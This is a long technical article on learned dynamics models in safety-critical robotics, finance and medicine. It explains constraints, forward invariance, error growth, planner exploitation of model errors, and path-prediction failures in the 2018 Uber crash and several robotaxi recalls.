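# Learned dynamics models in safety-critical robotics, finance and medicine

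## Learned dynamics models and the constraints placed on them

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to data, that predicts how a system will change. It takes the system's present state and, usually, an action, and returns either the next state or the state's rate of change. The system could be a car under a steering command, a patient after a dose of insulin, or a set of option prices over a trading day. Many of these functions are neural networks, which are flexible formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the predictions match recorded behaviour.

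Predictions from learned dynamics models often guide decisions in robotics, medicine and finance, where a bad prediction can injure a patient or bankrupt a firm. A low average error is therefore not enough. Engineers want some statements to hold every time, for example that a parked car with no throttle stays parked, or that an insulin pump never pushes its wearer's glucose below a dangerous level. The first is a requirement on what the model predicts, while the second is a requirement on what happens to a person. Both are called "constraints", and it is easy to satisfy one and wrongly assume that the other holds.

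### Three ways to write the model

The simplest form moves in steps:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the action, and f is the learned function. For a car, x might hold position, heading and speed, and u the steering angle and throttle. *Sampling-Based Nonlinear MPC of Neural Network Dynamics* (2022) follows this pattern, using a million data points generated from a simulated vehicle to train a network with four hidden layers. The network predicts the change in state, x(t+1) − x(t), and training minimizes the mean squared error.

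In a rollout, a model predicts further ahead by repeatedly taking its own output as input, so each step's error carries into the next. Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2020) measured the effect on a simulated building in *Constrained Neural Ordinary Differential Equations with Stability Guarantees*. For a black-box network trained to predict temperatures eight steps ahead, the lowest mean squared error they got was 0.04 over eight steps and 9.93 over a rollout of 2,016 steps.

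A patient's body does not move in steps, and an ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes it more naturally, by giving the rate of change at each instant:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

If f is a neural network, this is a neural ODE. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) derived it from the stepwise form. A network that adds a small correction to its state at every step works like Euler's method, the simplest way to solve an ODE numerically, and in the limit of ever smaller steps it becomes a differential equation. A solver can compute the state at any time, which suits medical records, where measurements are taken at irregular intervals. In a test on synthetic spirals with 30 of 100 points kept, the prediction error was 0.16, compared with 0.39 for a recurrent network, an older design for sequences. For blood glucose, x would hold glucose and insulin levels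 and u would hold the dose. *Hybrid$^2$ Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (2024) treats the intervention as an input in this way, so that a researcher can simulate what a different treatment would have done.

Prices need a random part as well. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) adds one:

dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dW

The drift f is the average motion, the diffusion g sets the size of the random motion, and dW is a stream of small independent shocks whose variance grows with the time elapsed. In a neural SDE, both f and g are neural networks, and two runs from the same starting point give different paths. In *Arbitrage-free neural-SDE market models*, Cohen, Reisinger and Wang (2021) built one for call options, which give the right to buy a stock at a set price on a set date. A single stock has many such options and their prices move together, so the model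 tracks the stock and a few underlying factors and calculates the option prices from the factors. They tested it on prices simulated from an established option model, not on market data.

Robotics, finance and medicine already have equations for their dynamics, and people learn models mostly because those equations leave something out. A drone near the ground meets disturbed air that standard lift and drag formulas miss. For cars, *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (2021) points to unknown road friction and to automatic gear shifting, which is very hard to write down explicitly. Patients differ, and data from one patient can be used to tailor a model to that patient. Cohen and colleagues observe that the usual option models assume constant parameters, yet the parameters change whenever traders refit them. In each field, a designer can keep the known equations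 and learn only the missing terms.

### From forecasts to actions

The least risky use of a learned dynamics model is forecasting. A nurse or trader reads the prediction and decides how to interpret it, and the next measurement shows how far off it was.

A learned model can also replace the real system as a simulator for testing or training a controller. *CAPE* (2026) evaluates control algorithms under learned vehicle dynamics, and *Estimating risks of option books using neural-SDE market models* (2022) uses a simulated market to estimate the risk of an options portfolio. Model errors do more harm in this use because the rollouts are long and run without measurements to correct them. If the simulated tyres grip too well, a controller trained on them will learn to corner too fast, and its test scores in the same simulator will be misleadingly high.

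Model predictive control uses a dynamics model to choose actions. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, a tutorial by Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), describes the process. The controller measures the current state and searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over a short horizon, considering only sequences whose predicted states stay within stated limits. It applies the first action, measures again and repeats. No person checks the prediction before the controller acts on it. Because the search compares many candidate actions and keeps the one that looks best, it also tends to favor actions that the model wrongly predicts will turn out well. New measurements correct the state at each step but do not correct the model.

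In finance, too, learned models are used to choose actions as well as to run simulations. *Hedging option books using neural-SDE market models* (2022) uses the same kind of market model to derive hedges, which are trades meant to offset a portfolio's risk.

### Constraints on the model and constraints on the system

Conformance is a learned model's agreement with a known law of the system it models. The law may be a simple statement, such as "more insulin lowers glucose", or a whole reference model. In *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) say that a learned model f conforms to a trusted model M, within a tolerance δ, if every component of f(x, u) is within δ of the same component of M(x, u) for every state x and action u. For a racing car, their M is a simple set of equations that encodes Newton's laws. Training on good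 data does not guarantee conformance. They cite a network trained on real driving data that failed to predict that a car at rest with zero throttle stays at rest. A conforming model stays close to M even where M is wrong, so conformance is most useful when the law is well established.

A safe set is the set of states that the system may occupy. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe it with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For example, if glucose must stay at or above 70 milligrams per decilitre, then h(x) = x − 70, where x is the glucose level. The set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it, and Ames and colleagues define safety as forward invariance. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the system and its controller.

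Making a model obey physiology and keeping a patient within safe limits are separate requirements, and neither can replace the other. In a hypothetical example, a patient's glucose is 200, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50, regardless of timing. Her controller has a perfect model of her, but its only instruction is to lower glucose as far as it can with at most three units. It gives all three, and her glucose falls to 50, as the model predicted. This is well below the safe minimum of 70, which the instruction did not include, even though the model was consistent with physiology.

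Suppose the controller now has the floor but a worse model, in which each unit lowers glucose by only 25. The controller targets 125, calculates that this takes three units, checks that 125 is above 70, and gives three units. Her glucose falls to 50 again, because the controller checked only the predicted glucose against the safe set. The worse model still conforms to the law "more insulin lowers glucose", which fixes the direction of the effect but not its size.

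Researchers acknowledge that safety guarantees depend on how closely the model matches the real system. Drgoňa and colleagues explain in their tutorial that model predictive control can guarantee that a system respects its limits if the model captures the real dynamics perfectly, the problem is solvable at the outset and the designer has chosen the cost function properly. Ames and colleagues likewise note that noise and modelling errors may force a real system out of a set that, in theory, it never leaves.

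### Hard and soft constraints

Either sort of requirement can be hard or soft. A hard constraint must hold for every input or at every moment, even if violating it would improve accuracy. A soft constraint is a penalty added to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so it discourages violations but does not rule them out.

The building study by Drgoňa and colleagues shows the usual recipe. If a predicted temperature x should not fall below a bound L, the violation is s = max(0, L − x), and training minimises

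(prediction error)² + λs²

where the designer picks the weight λ. Say λ is 10 and some prediction falls 0.1 below the bound. The penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If that violation lowers the squared prediction error by more than 0.1, it stays. The penalty also acts only on the training data, and leaves the model free to misbehave on inputs that the data lack.

Soft constraints can still be useful, but they do not reliably reduce error. When the black-box building model was trained on predictions 128 steps ahead, penalties reduced the best error over the long rollout from 2.59 to 0.22. At 64 steps, the error was slightly higher with penalties (2.47) than without them (2.24). *HardNet* (2024) contrasts penalties, which are easy to add but guarantee nothing, with methods that build the constraint into the network's output layer, where it holds by construction. The crudest of these methods is clipping,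 which replaces negative outputs with zero when a quantity cannot be negative. This satisfies the constraint but does not ensure that the output is accurate.

### A test at the edge of the set

Forward invariance sounds hard to establish, with infinitely many starting points and no end to the time. For an ODE there is a shortcut, due to Nagumo in the 1940s. The state moves continuously, so it cannot leave a set without crossing the edge. It is enough to look at the edge and check that the motion there does not point outward:

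dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

Ames and colleagues give this as a necessary and sufficient condition, provided the slope of h is not zero on the edge. Checking it does not require solving the equation.

Let x be the amount of insulin in a patient's blood, in arbitrary units. A pump adds it at a rate u between 0 and 5 per hour, and the body clears half of what is present per hour:

dx/dt = u − 0.5x

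If the set is the interval from 0 to 10, only its two endpoints need checking. At x = 0, the rate of change is u, which is never negative. At x = 10, it is u − 5, which is never positive. A level that starts between 0 and 10 therefore stays there, whatever the pump does within its limits. If the pump's maximum were 6, the level could rise above 10.

Suppose that someone learns this equation from data, and training returns

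dx/dt = u − 0.5x − 0.1

An offset of 0.1 would barely affect an average error, but at x = 0, with the pump off, it makes the rate −0.1, so the predicted amount of insulin falls below zero and settles towards −0.2. One such point on the boundary disproves the claim that the state stays inside the interval, and *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) rejects an interval for this reason. The example also shows that the test serves both purposes, since the lower limit reflects the fact that amounts can't be negative and the upper limit is chosen for safety. *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (2022) turns the test into conditions on a network's weights.

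Passing the general test for forward invariance does not guarantee that every solution stays in the set. For example, the equation dx/dt = −2√|x| passes the test at x = 0, where the motion is zero. A state that starts there can stay there, but x = −t² solves the same equation from the same start and leaves the set. Raynaud, Maghenem and Hably (2025) therefore attach only "weak" forward invariance to the test, meaning that from each starting point some solution stays, but perhaps not all. Ordinary neural ODEs avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues note that solutions are unique when the weights are finite and the network uses standard nonlinearities such as tanh or ReLU.

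For stepwise models, checking only the edge of the set is not enough, because a single step can jump from inside the set to outside it. The check must cover every x in the set and every permitted action, and confirm that f(x, u) is also in the set. Solving an ODE with too large a step can cause the same problem. With the pump off, a single five-hour Euler step from x = 1 gives 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, even though the equation is correct. Random shocks require a stricter test. Control barrier functions extend the edge condition to the whole set so that a controller can use it to choose actions.

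Checking those two points was a small verification, meaning a mathematical proof that a property holds for all inputs in a stated region. Testing samples, however many, doesn't prove that the property holds for the inputs between them. The tutorial by Drgoňa and colleagues also counts simulation and sampling as safety verification, but acknowledges that they often give up completeness. With more than one state variable, the edge is a curve or a surface instead of two points, and checking all of it can take a lot of computation. The proof is also about the equation, so it guarantees that a real patient's insulin stays below 10 only if, at that level, her body clears at least the 5 units per hour that the equation assumes.

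## How a small prediction error becomes an unsafe action

A learned dynamics model can do well on the usual accuracy test and still fail when a controller uses it. The test averages the model's one-step prediction errors on measurements not used in training. A controller runs rollouts many steps long and uses them to compare hundreds of candidate actions. It also steers the system into states that the training data may not cover, and it may run for years.

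### Errors grow along a rollout

Suppose that, along the path the real system takes, the model's prediction of the next state is never off by more than e. After one step of a rollout, the predicted state is off by at most e. The second step adds a fresh error of up to e, and it also starts from a slightly wrong state. How much the wrong start matters depends on the model's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two states under the same action. The old error grows to at most Le, so the total is at most Le + e. After H steps the limit is

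e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply eH when L = 1. With e = 0.01 and H = 50, the limit is 0.5 for L = 1 and about 11.6 for L = 1.1. For L = 0.9 it stays below 0.1, however long the rollout.

In the insulin pump equation, dx/dt = u − 0.5x, an error in the estimate of the present amount of insulin fades as the body clears it. With a pole balanced on end, the error grows, because a small lean soon becomes a large one. A one-step test does not show whether a system's errors will fade or grow, and *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that developers typically train models on one-step errors alone.

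The formula gives a worst case, and real errors partly cancel. But e is also a worst-case value, so a low average error on test data does not mean that e is small.

### An average can hide a dangerous error

Take a glucose model that is off by 5 milligrams per decilitre on 999 predictions in 1,000 and by 50 on the remaining one. Its root-mean-square error is

√((999 × 5² + 50²)/1,000) ≈ 5.24

Suppose a model that predicts blood glucose makes one error of 50 mg/dL in about every 1,000 predictions. Its average test error would be 5 mg/dL without that prediction, and including it barely changes the average. But an error of 50 is enough to predict 110 for a patient who is heading for 60. A controller that makes a prediction every five minutes makes 288 a day, so it would encounter such an error about twice a week.

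Research in model-based reinforcement learning has examined how loosely a model's accuracy is connected to good control. In this method, a program learns by trial and error to collect a high reward, and much of the trial and error takes place inside a learned dynamics model. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,000 learned models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. Each model was scored by the probability it gave to what actually happened and by the reward a controller earned using it. Higher accuracy on recordings of expert performance tended to go with higher reward, but accuracy on data spread across all the states had no clear relationship with reward.

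Lambert and colleagues then took one cart model, which had a reward of 176, and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its weights. They searched for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the accuracy score. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy score rose slightly. The experiment shows that a validation score cannot rule out a model that controls the cart badly. It doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a model, because they made this one bad on purpose. They use the term "objective mismatch" for the problem of training a model for accuracy and then using it for control.

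Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) warn in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Rare errors can therefore matter more than they would if the agent encountered them only by chance.

### A search favours actions that the model overrates

A planner that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that action's value, even when the model's individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose 100 actions are equally good, and the model's estimate of each one's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The planner then picks the action with the largest error, which averages about 2.5. With 1,000 actions the average is about 3.2, so a more thorough search makes the overestimate worse.

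Every action in this example is equally good, so the choice does no harm. It does harm when some candidates are bad and the model's errors are large enough to rank one of them first. Errors are often largest for actions that are rare in the data, so the model ranks unfamiliar actions first more often than it should.

A well-known early case comes from a video game. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained networks to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game, where it had to survive monsters' fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which is impossible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as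 an agent optimising against a network's quirks.

With almost all randomness removed from the learned game, controllers survived an average of 2,086 steps in it but 193 in the real game, where random play survived 210. The monsters in this version of the learned game never fired, whatever the controller did, so clever exploitation does not explain the high score. With more randomness, controllers averaged 918 steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one. The added randomness made the learned game's flaws harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn from.

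The term "model exploitation" became standard after this work. *RENEW* (2026) defines it as the discovery of transitions that a model predicts incorrectly and that yield high returns in the model but not in the true environment.

Current systems still have this problem. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that use latent world models, which are learned dynamics models that predict compressed summaries of camera images. The standard planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 iterations. Tian and colleagues ran the plan from each iteration in a simulator. One task consisted of 148 problems in which an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted cost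 kept falling throughout those 30 iterations. After 60 iterations, the success rate was 28%.

They also measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans was real. On average, it was 85% at iteration 10 of the search but only 44% at iteration 20, when the planner was choosing mostly on model error. Predicted cost could not be used to identify the bad plans, because it was about as low for plans that failed as for plans that worked.

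The standard planner did worst on this task because the stored positions in the training data disagreed with the images, which led the model to underestimate by half how far an action moves the agent. The model's validation loss was still normal. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose to 82%. Bad labels in one dataset do not explain all the failures, however. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven ended up failing 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved at some earlier iteration. The other six lost at most 8%.

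In a robot-arm task in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the learned model predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp had missed, and a planner trained inside the model exploited this error. Better search could not help, but further training on the planner's own failures raised success on the harder problems from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

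### Can a better model avoid exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions, by their expected total reward in the model and in reality. If policies can vary continuously and the choice among them matters, either the model's ranking of all policies exactly matches their ranking in reality, or the model reverses the order of at least one pair.

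If a small change to a policy raises its value in reality but lowers it in the model, the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. To rule out such reversals everywhere, the direction of steepest improvement in the model must always match the direction in reality, and then the two rankings of policies are identical.

The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and it says nothing about how bad the reversed pair is. The paper itself concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. It therefore also calculates how far ahead one can plan without a large reversal. Let δ be the largest gap between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, measured as total variation distance, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. No pair of policies is reversed by more than ε in both the model and reality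 if the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards count, is at most

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

If ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single step, the horizon can be 11 steps when δ is 0.01 and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001. A hundredfold improvement in the model therefore allows a horizon about nine times as long.

### The system moves away from the data

Training data reflect the behaviour of whoever was in control when they were recorded. If a careful driver always slowed down before bends, the data contain no fast bends, and a controller that minimises lap time will soon drive in conditions the model was not trained on. In medical records, a patient or doctor was in control and gave insulin with meals, which also distorts what a model learns about the effect of insulin.

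In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in simulation. They trained a model on data from one policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and tracked the model's error as the policy changed. The error rose as the policy moved further from the original, but it rose more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

Janner and colleagues also proved that the real return is at least the predicted return minus a correction. The correction grows with the model's error, the change in policy, and the square of the effective horizon, so the guarantee quickly becomes useless. For rewards of at most 1, an effective horizon of 100 steps, a model error of 0.01 and no change in policy, the correction is 198, while the highest possible return is 100. They call their analysis overly pessimistic and use measured errors instead.

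The system can change even if the controller does not. In *Staying Alive*, Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on simulated systems and then let the systems drift. In a chemical reactor with a slowly changing reaction rate, the normalised squared error of a model that was not updated rose from 0.099 on validation data to 0.736 over 36 hours. In a one-variable system, the mean absolute error rose from 0.0012 to 0.12.

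The results for their simulated patient with type II diabetes are harder to interpret. The model learned from five years of data and predicted glucose, insulin and digestion up to an hour ahead. Over the following year, the patient's insulin sensitivity fell from 0.5 to 0.3, a faster decline than Hammond and colleagues would expect in practice. Yet without updates, the model's average error was 0.060, no higher than the 0.061 on validation data. Adjusting all the weights after each new measurement cut the error to 0.012, while occasional retraining on recent data did not help. The average could still hide a growing glucose error, because it covers six quantities and insulin sensitivity enters the equation for only glucose. The study also had no learned controller choosing doses, so it does not show what harm an old model would do.

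Constantly updating a model can also be dangerous. In a simulated refinery, one sensor slowly became inaccurate, and the updated model learned to predict its false readings. A temporary change in a patient could mislead a model in a similar way. If the model adapts to an illness that weakens the effect of insulin, the controller will give too much insulin after the illness ends, until the model adapts again.

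### What a penalty leaves open

A soft constraint may not prevent rare violations of a bound, because training averages the penalty over many points, just as it averages the error. The glucose model above has a mean squared error of about 27. If one prediction in 1,000 breaks a bound by 5 and the penalty weight is 10, the violation adds 10 × 25/1,000 = 0.25 to the loss, less than 1%, so training can easily leave it uncorrected. A much larger weight would penalize the violation more heavily but might worsen the fit elsewhere.

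Designers can extend the penalty beyond the training data by adding artificial inputs, because a check such as "more insulin lowers glucose" needs no measured outcome. However, they cannot cover all possible inputs. Ten values for each of six state variables and two control inputs make 100 million combinations. A planner can search between and beyond the checked points, where a model error may be the reason an action looks good.

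A stability guarantee can also fail when training only penalises violations of a condition the guarantee depends on. The tutorial by Drgoňa and colleagues describes a linear model whose next state is a matrix K times the present one. To keep predictions from growing without bound, the designer writes K as a product of three matrices. The outer two are meant only to rotate or reflect the state, and the middle one scales it by factors below 1. The designer can either construct the outer matrices so that they never stretch the state, or only penalise stretching during training. If the middle factor is 0.98 and the outer matrices are exact, a gap of 1 between two states shrinks to about 0.36 in 50 steps. If the penalty leaves a 5% stretch, the factor per step can be as high as 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, and in the worst case the gap grows to about 4.2 over the same 50 steps.

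Hard constraints also have limits, because they remove only the errors they describe. A guarantee about the direction of each action's effect would not have stopped the planner in the two-room task, because the model got the size of the effect wrong.

### How far caution goes in practice

Many practitioners would argue, with some evidence, that a mix of penalties, ensembles and cautious planning is usually enough. An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task, and disagreement among them suggests that the data are thin. Janner and colleagues reported that combining an ensemble with short rollouts from recorded real states was enough to prevent model exploitation in their simulated tests. Short rollouts help because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, learned models are often accurate over short horizons even when their long rollouts are unreliable.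 *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refines the method by continuing a rollout only while it stays in a region where the model seems accurate enough.

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the two-room task, and the results support both sides.

| Remedy | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None, 30 search iterations | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
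| Stop the search at its best iteration | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Penalise actions that do not match the predicted states | 76% |
| Stop each search after 10 iterations and allow a second plan | 88% |

The ensemble may have done poorly because models trained on the same wrong positions can agree on the same wrong answer. The penalty on mismatched actions did much better, but the planner still ended up failing 10% of the problems it had solved at some point. On tasks where the planner was already sound, this penalty did not significantly improve results, and on one of them success fell from 100% to 92%.

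Replanning was the most effective remedy here because it gave the agent another try from its true position. It was less effective on the cube-moving task, where the standard planner reached only 70% even with replanning. Replanning also depends on the first failure being harmless. An agent that stops on the wrong side of a simulated wall can try again, but a patient's insulin dose cannot be removed once injected. Training on failures, as in the robot-arm study, has the same limitation because the failures must happen first.

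## Robots and vehicles whose models break the laws of motion

Some mistakes in a model of a car or a robot can be found without test data because they break the laws of motion. A model that predicts a car parked on level ground will drive off by itself is wrong, however low its average error. Other mistakes are as dangerous but physically possible, such as wrong predictions about what a person will do. For example, software might predict that a driver will pull out of a driveway when she is about to stop.

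### What the model must obey and what the machine must avoid

| Constraint | What it rules out | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rest without force | A parked car that rolls away on level ground | Law of motion |
| Solid bodies do not overlap | A path through a wall or another car | Law of motion |
| Geometry of jointed vehicles | Two halves of a bus that drift apart | Law of motion |
| Limits on steering and torque | A wheel that turns past its stop, a motor stronger than it is | Physical limit, often with a stricter safety limit inside it |
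| Minimum distance to people | A robot arm that swings too close to a worker | Safety requirement |

A dynamics model used for planning should include the laws of motion. If the model allows a robot to pass through walls, a planner searching for the shortest route across a building will choose a path through them.

A safety requirement should constrain the planner's choice of actions. If a designer instead forces the model to predict only states in which the robot is at least a metre from every person, the model can never predict a collision with a person, and a planner that relies on it will rate every action as safe.

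A car's braking can be limited both by physics and by its operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board reports both limits for a test car that Uber ran in Arizona in 2018. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity) on one road, and Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g. From 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, the car needs about 22 metres to stop at the physical limit and 29 metres at Uber's cap. A learned model with no physical limit might predict that doubling the brake command from Uber's cap would double the deceleration and stop the car in about 14 metres, which was impossible for that car on that road.

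### The parked car that drifts

Sridhar and colleagues cite a learned model that failed to keep a parked car at rest. The example comes from *Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models* (2019), in which Narasimhamurthy, Kushner and colleagues checked whether neural networks obey known laws, in this case Newton's first law.

Sridhar and colleagues found the same fault in networks that they trained themselves. They ran each model of a car for 20 steps, starting at rest with zero control inputs. The car drifted in the predictions of both ordinary networks and networks trained with an augmented Lagrangian, a method that adjusts the penalties on violated constraints as training proceeds. Only their constrained models, which clip each prediction to a range computed from a reference model, predicted that the car would stay still.

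Gaps in recorded driving can produce this fault, as a small invented example shows. A car coasts with no throttle, and only air drag slows it:

dv/dt = −0.001v²

Someone records the car at speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second and fits a straight line to the data. Least squares gives

dv/dt = 0.217 − 0.03v

The line's error never exceeds 0.017 metres per second squared across the recorded speeds, so it would do well on a test set from the same drives. But at v = 0 it gives a forward acceleration of 0.217 metres per second squared. It therefore predicts that a parked car will start moving, reach 1.9 metres per second after ten seconds and eventually settle at 7.2 metres per second.

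Unlike a linear model, a neural network can fit curves, but ordinary training does not determine the shape of those curves outside the data. Engineers record drives to capture motion, so the recordings may include little data from a stationary car. In such data, a car with zero throttle is usually coasting, so a network can learn to associate zero throttle with forward movement.

Training on recordings of parked cars would help, but it would not guarantee that the model predicts an acceleration of exactly zero. The squared-error loss is almost the same for a prediction of 0.001 metres per second squared, which in a rollout moves a parked car 1.8 metres in a minute. This error would hardly affect a racing controller, whose car is almost never parked, but a controller meant to hold a vehicle still would correct for movement that is not happening.

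### Path prediction in the Uber crash

A self-driving car also needs a model of everyone else on the road. Other drivers and pedestrians are harder to model than the car itself because their intentions are unknown.

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. According to the NTSB, the software classified each detected object and assigned a goal to most classes. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from its goal and its earlier tracked positions.

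When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. The woman's class changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
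| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

She was crossing the road, but none of these predictions had her continuing across it. They contradicted the basic physical fact that a moving body keeps its velocity unless something changes it. Changing the label the computer gave her did not change her velocity. Two of her earlier positions and the time between them would have been enough to estimate her direction and speed.

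A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact could have prevented the crash, though with little margin. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was then about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake, and on how quickly braking could build up, allowed a stop in about 42 metres. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car was less than 30 metres away and could no longer stop within those limits.

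Prediction was only one of the failures. Once the software detected the emergency, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision it could not avoid. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators and its safety culture.

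Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation that Uber itself ran, using the sensor data from the crash and a newer version of the software that also contained other changes. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact.

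The NTSB's account of the path prediction describes design rules and never mentions a learned predictor. For instance, the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The crash is therefore not evidence that a learned model failed, although a designer could put the same rules around a neural network and lose the same information.

### Recalls over a bus, a towed pickup and a driveway

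Companies that run robotaxis in the United States file recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and several of these reports concern wrong predictions. In each case below, the company's remedy was to install new software on its own fleet.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, recalled the software on 300 vehicles after one of them drove into the back of a San Francisco bus on 23 March 2023. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a hinge. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections as the bus left a stop. The bus then moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software still predicted that the hidden front was moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

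This prediction correctly kept the two sections of the bus together. However, the software inferred the motion of the visible rear section from the hidden front section, even though the rear was measurably slowing and the hinge meant the front had to be slowing too. A constraint that keeps the sections joined would have helped only if the software also gave fresh measurements more weight than old assumptions. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and installed a corrected version two days after the crash.

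In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles and describes a towed vehicle whose rearmost wheels were turned, so that it stayed at an angle to the tow truck as it moved.

Normally a towed vehicle does fall into line. Let γ be its angle to the direction of travel, v the speed and ℓ the distance from the hitch to its rolling wheels. If the tow truck drives straight and the tyres do not slip sideways, then

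dγ/dt = −(v/ℓ) sin γ

and the angle shrinks to zero. The pickup was facing backwards, so the wheels rolling at the rear were its steerable front wheels. If those wheels are fixed at an angle δ, the equation becomes

dγ/dt = −(v/(ℓ cos δ)) sin(γ − δ)

and the angle settles at δ instead. With δ = 20 degrees and ℓ = 4 metres, the wheels run about 1.4 metres to one side of the hitch for as long as the tow lasts. That is how a vehicle towed down the middle of a road can stick out into the next lane.

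Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch." Neither it nor the recall report states which path the software predicted. A model that expected the pickup to straighten out, or to go where it was pointing, would have been wrong. The second collision shows that every car in a fleet shares the same software faults. Two Waymo cars made the same mistake within minutes of each other, in a situation the company called exceptionally rare.

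On 8 April 2025, a passenger car in Las Vegas edged towards the lane of an empty robotaxi from Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right (Carrier Management, 2025). The car stopped instead, and they collided. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that can occur when the robotaxi is going faster than 40 mph.

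The prediction that the other car would keep going broke no law of motion. The error was planning for only that outcome when another was also plausible. Zoox confirmed by simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph, presumably because a slower car has time to correct a wrong prediction. Knowing this let the company resume driverless service in areas with lower maximum speeds two days after the crash, before it had corrected the predictor.

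Falsely predicting danger can also hurt people. In April 2024, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco after the software, in Zoox's words, "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked unnecessarily hard. Four days earlier, another motorcycle had hit a Zoox vehicle in Las Vegas when the software braked too hard for a cyclist alongside. NHTSA investigated the hard braking and concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox filed a recall in March 2025. Making the predictor more cautious therefore doesn't necessarily make the car safer, since each false alarm can make it do something that the people behind it don't expect.

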